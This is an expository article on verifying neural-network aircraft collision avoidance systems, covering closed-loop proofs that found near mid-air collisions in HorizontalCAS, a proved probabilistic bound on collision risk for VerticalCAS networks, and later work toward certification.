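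Their method works backwards from the NMACs. It divides all possible NMAC states into about 1.27 million sets, by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are closing vertically. For each set, it computes where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and runs the networks to check whether they would have given the advisory that leads there. It repeats this step until no earlier state is possible or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. If the aircraft get that far apart, the method has found a complete path from a valid start to an NMAC.

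To keep the number of cases finite, the method rounds the state before each run of a network. A path it finds might therefore exist only in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks. They found real NMACs in less than a minute.

In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship. The network advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but an NMAC still follows. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve this, but the NMAC was avoidable even without one. The fastest intruder in the operating range flies at 1,200 feet per second and takes about 50 seconds to arrive. In that time the slowest ownship, at 100 feet per second, covers 5,000 feet, ten times the horizontal limit of an NMAC.

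In a more worrying case, the intruder comes from behind while the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. The network turns the ownship back into that path, causing an NMAC that would not have happened otherwise.

A third case lasts 159 seconds and may point to a flaw in how the networks represent direction. A few seconds before the NMAC, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder's bearing passes directly behind the ownship, where the input jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. These values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

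The method did prove safety for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots), but only for the system with rounded inputs. Those speeds are faster than airliners cruise, so the proof leaves out most of the operating range. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, Bak and Tran again found an NMAC with the original networks.

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned the problem into a series of eight tests. The early ones vary only one or two quantities, such as the intruder's heading. The last varies the intruder's position and heading and the speeds of both aircraft, and Sheikhi and Bak considered it out of reach for the tools of the time. Optional versions add turning intruders, sensor noise and delayed responses. Closed-loop problems now have their own category in another annual competition, ARCH-COMP, which Sasaki et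 al. (2026) describe as a complement to VNN-COMP.

None of these NMACs shows that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. The networks imitate an early prototype, whereas regulators approved ACAS X as a table of costs. The networks also give only turn advisories, while ACAS Xu can advise climbs and descents too. Bak and Tran did not run the original table through the same encounters, so some of the faults may come from the table rather than from its compression.

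Their search also does not show how often such NMACs would happen. For comparison, Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. A batch contained an average of about 17 NMACs when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the vertical separation was shrinking. But they drew speeds and headings evenly from the whole operating range, which is not how aircraft fly in practice. To bound the risk, a proof must also account for how likely each aircraft movement is, as Sydney Katz's 2021 work on VerticalCAS does.

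## A proved bound on the collision risk of a neural network controller

Closed-loop proofs like the one for HorizontalCAS determine only whether the aircraft can reach an NMAC, so an extremely unlikely NMAC counts as much as a likely one.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) also analysed VerticalCAS, their simplified system for vertical advisories. Their proof held as long as the ownship's acceleration stayed within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value. When they allowed a difference of 6, the proof failed because they found a path to an NMAC. Their analysis could not show how likely that path was, or even whether the real system could follow it.

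*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC with a neural network version of VerticalCAS. Under a specific model of how the aircraft move, the probability is below 6.05 percent from every state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The paper bounds the probability because a yes-or-no analysis has to call a system unsafe even when an NMAC is very unlikely. For example, suppose a pilot accelerates the wrong way in one second out of five, and ten wrong seconds in a row would cause an NMAC. The probability of ten in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

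### The networks and the aircraft model

VerticalCAS has nine advisories: "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", and six that call for a climb or descent of at least 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. Its table covers 36.4 million states and takes up 1.22 GB.

Nine networks replace the table, one for each previous advisory. Each takes the other four state variables of the vertical logic as inputs: the relative altitude, the two vertical rates and the countdown τ to the loss of horizontal separation. Each has five hidden layers of 25 ReLU units and nine outputs, one score per advisory. This gives each network about 3,000 weights and biases, less than a quarter as many as one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks.

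The aircraft model gives each aircraft a random vertical acceleration every second. The intruder is equally likely to keep its vertical rate, accelerate upwards at g/8 or accelerate downwards at g/8. The ownship's options depend on the advisory. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, it accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 50 percent, upwards at g/2 with probability 30 percent, and downwards at g/3 with probability 20 percent, which represents a pilot's mistake. The ownship always responds to the previous advisory, which adds a short delay to the model.

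### Computing the bound

Probabilistic model checking can find the probability of an NMAC when there are finitely many states. It gives each NMAC state a value of 1 and works backwards, much as a computer does to compute the ACAS X table. But a network accepts any number within its input range, so there are infinitely many states. Katz and her co-authors therefore divide the inputs into boxes, called cells, and compute one upper bound on this probability for each cell.

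They first use ReluVal, a verification tool that is fast on small networks, to find every advisory that the network could issue somewhere in the cell. ReluVal tracks the range of each unit as a formula in the inputs, which is more precise than tracking only its lowest and highest values. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, using only those two values gives a range of −1 to 1 for x − x, while the formula gives exactly 0.

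The bound for a cell c is then

P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ max P(c′)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, which is one combination of accelerations for the two aircraft. The first maximum is over the advisories a possible in the cell, and the second is over the cells c′ that the aircraft could enter with that advisory and outcome. Every cell that overlaps the NMAC region, where τ is 0 and the vertical separation is under 100 feet, has the value 1. The equation resembles the Bellman equation used to compute the ACAS X table, but it uses the worst advisory instead of the best.

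In the following example, the previous advisory was to climb, and the intruder keeps its vertical rate. ReluVal finds that the network could advise either "climb" or "clear of conflict" in a cell. Each outcome could lead to several cells, and the last two columns show invented ranges for the bounds of those cells.

| Ownship's acceleration | Probability | Next cells after "climb" | Next cells after "clear of conflict" |
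|---|---|---|---|
| Up at g/3 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Up at g/2 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Down at g/3 | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.20 |

Taking the worst next cell in each row gives 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.033 for "climb". The same calculation for "clear of conflict" gives 0.066, which is the larger of the two and so is the bound for the whole cell.

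This overestimates the risk in two ways. First, the network may advise "clear of conflict" only in one corner of the cell, and a bound of 0.033 would hold in the rest of it. Second, the calculation assumes the aircraft moves to the worst next cell, but most points in the cell do not lead there. With the lowest values in the table, "climb" would give only 0.015. This second error builds up because each of the calculation's 40 steps can move the aircraft slightly closer to danger than the model allows.

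### Splitting cells

Smaller cells reduce both errors, but making every cell small would take too much computing, so Katz and her co-authors split only the cells where reducing the errors matters.

Before the probability calculation, the program divides the input space into cells, starting with one cell that covers all the inputs. Whenever ReluVal finds more than one possible advisory in a cell, the program splits it, unless the cell is already at the minimum size. The small cells end up along the boundaries between advisories. To reduce the number of calls to ReluVal, the program first runs the network at the corners of each cell. If the corners give different advisories, it splits the cell immediately, and only along the inputs where the corners differ. The full problem took 656 seconds with this method, compared with 2,500 seconds when halving every input at each split and an estimated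 16,000 seconds when using only cells of the minimum size.

During the probability calculation, the program also splits a cell if the next cells for a single outcome have very different bounds. In the example, the widest range is 0.10 to 0.20, a difference of 0.10, so any threshold below that would cause a split. A similar rule splits cells where the possible advisories give very different results.

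Katz and her co-authors first tested these rules on a reduced problem where the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. They chose this rate because the errors were largest at high vertical rates. The table shows the highest bound for any cell 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation.

| Splitting during the calculation | Cells | Time (seconds) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
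| Next cells differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| Next cells differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| Next cells differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| Next cells or advisories differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

A bound of 1.0 is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Nearly all the improvement came from the rule for next cells. The rule for advisories quadrupled the computing time and lowered the bound by only 12 percent, probably because the earlier splitting had already removed most of that error. Even the finest version needed only about 5 percent as many cells as a uniform grid, which has 236 million.

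### The result for the full problem

The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. From 40 seconds out, it gave these bounds:

| Starting state | Bound on the probability of an NMAC |
|---|---|
| Worst state | 0.0605 |
| Both aircraft level | 0.0473 |
| Ownship climbing at 60 feet per second, intruder level | 0.0462 |
| Both climbing at 60 feet per second | 0.0437 |

In the worst state, the intruder is about 660 feet below the ownship. The ownship is descending at almost 100 feet per second, the limit of the networks' input range, and the intruder at about 78. At those rates, the ownship would reach the intruder's altitude in about 30 seconds.

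Katz and her co-authors compared the bound with two other estimates of the risk. One comes from ordinary model checking of the VerticalCAS table, and the other from 1,000 random simulations at each of various starting points. All three show high risk in the same regions. The bound is never below the other two, and they call it tight because it stays close to them. Only the bound is a guarantee, because the table's values between grid points are interpolated and the simulations cover only some starting points. All three use the same aircraft model, so their agreement does not show that the model is realistic.

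Early in the project, the method also exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the network's policy. The authors think they might otherwise have overlooked it.

### What the guarantee covers

The 6 percent figure from 2021 and the 1.48 percent risk ratio for an early ACAS Xa measure different things. The 2021 figure is the highest bound for any starting state and assumes that the aircraft will come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, while a risk ratio is based on averages over many encounters.

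As an invented example, suppose 1 percent of encounters start in states with a 6 percent chance of an NMAC and the rest start in states with a 0.1 percent chance. The average risk is about 0.16 percent. If the average without the system would be 5 percent, the risk ratio is about 0.03, even though the risk in the worst states is 6 percent. Averaging the cells' bounds, weighted by how often encounters start in each cell, would give an upper bound on the average risk, but the study does not include this calculation.

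The guarantee also depends on the aircraft model, which Katz and her co-authors describe as conservative. The model is conservative in some respects, such as having the ownship accelerate up or down at g/3 about two thirds of the time after a "clear of conflict" advisory, which is much rougher than normal flight.

But the model treats each second's mistake as independent, so the probability of five wrong seconds in a row is only 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. A real crew may keep flying against its advisory, as one did over Überlingen. If 2 percent of crews did the same and half of those encounters ended in an NMAC, they would add one percentage point to the risk.

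The calculation also assumes that the networks receive the exact state, without sensor errors. It checks vertical separation only at the moment when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Aircraft that meet head-on pass each other within a second or two, but in a slow overtake they can stay within 500 feet for much longer. Julian and Kochenderfer's yes-or-no analysis did cover the time after horizontal separation is lost.

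A network with a low collision risk can still have a fault worth fixing. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) compares vertical collision avoidance networks with a set of manoeuvres that earlier work had proved safe. In one case, a network that had just advised a climb switched to advising an unsafe descent. A yes-or-no safety check finds such a fault even if it would rarely matter.

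Finally, the method works only for networks with few inputs, since each extra input doubles the number of corners of a cell. Katz and her co-authors say it will not scale well to images. Faster verification tools would only partly help, because the first round of verification took 11 minutes out of about ten days.

### Later work on probabilistic guarantees

Later studies address several of these limits, mostly on other systems.

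The 2021 method can only handle a finite list of outcomes, such as three possible accelerations. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) allows continuous disturbances by dividing them into ranges. Each range has a fixed probability and leads to a group of cells, and the calculation assumes the worst cell in the group. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this gives tighter guarantees than the more common interval MDP, which stores only a lowest and highest probability for each next cell. The 2021 method already gives each outcome a fixed probability and assumes the worst cell, so the main gain for VerticalCAS would be a more realistic range of accelerations.

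The probabilities could come from data. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to build a model from sampled trajectories when the distribution of the disturbances is unknown. Such a method, applied to recordings of real pilots, might replace the assumed 20 percent rate of mistakes. It would still miss long-lasting mistakes unless the state included what the pilot was doing. *VeRecycle* (2025) shows how to keep a guarantee when the model turns out to be wrong in a known part of the state space.

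Other researchers have proved much smaller risks. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train a second network to give each state a number. A verifier then checks that the number is high in unsafe states and falls on average as the system moves. If the number starts at 1 and is at least a million in every unsafe state, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most one in a million. Such large numbers make the network hard to verify, so the method uses their logarithms. The researchers proved that systems reach their target and avoid unsafe states with probabilities as high as 99.9999 percent, but VerticalCAS may be harder to verify than the systems they tested.

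Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, bound the probability that a network satisfies a property when its inputs have bell-curve sensor noise. They split the inputs into boxes, which a verifier sorts as safe, unsafe or undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound, and 1 minus that of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. For property 2 on one of the ACAS Xu networks, their method put this probability between 98.5 and 100 percent in 47 seconds. An earlier tool, ProbStar, took 316 seconds and gave a range of 93.4 to 99.7 percent. These figures are for single decisions, not whole encounters.

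For controllers that take images as input, *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) replaces the camera with a network that generates an image from the system's state. The analysis can then divide up the few state variables instead of thousands of pixels. The guarantee depends on how closely the generated images match real ones.

### From a proof to certification

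In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues expect new approval procedures for neural networks and write that these would have to consider the wider system around the network. Julian and Kochenderfer's work on VerticalCAS found a problem and a solution that a test of the network alone would have missed. When pilots took up to three seconds to respond, the network could lead to an NMAC by repeatedly reversing its advice. The same network passed when an extra rule outside it blocked repeated reversals.

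Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) take a narrower approach in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They compare VerticalCAS networks with the original table at every grid point and store the correct advisory wherever a network is wrong. The combined system therefore matches the table at all of these points, and it rounds any other input to the nearest one. They argue that this meets several of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposed objectives for machine learning, including a measurable limit on how far a network's behaviour may depart from what it learned.

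The networks were right at 97.8 percent of grid points, but the corrections for the rest took up 221 MiB. Storing the best advisory for every state, at one byte each, would take only about 35 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding would shrink the whole system to about 20 MiB.

Agreement with the table also does not show that the table is safe, which the 2021 method can help determine. VerticalCAS is much simpler than a certified system. It covers vertical rates up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the ACAS Xa standard goes up to 10,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xa table would have about 30 times as many states.
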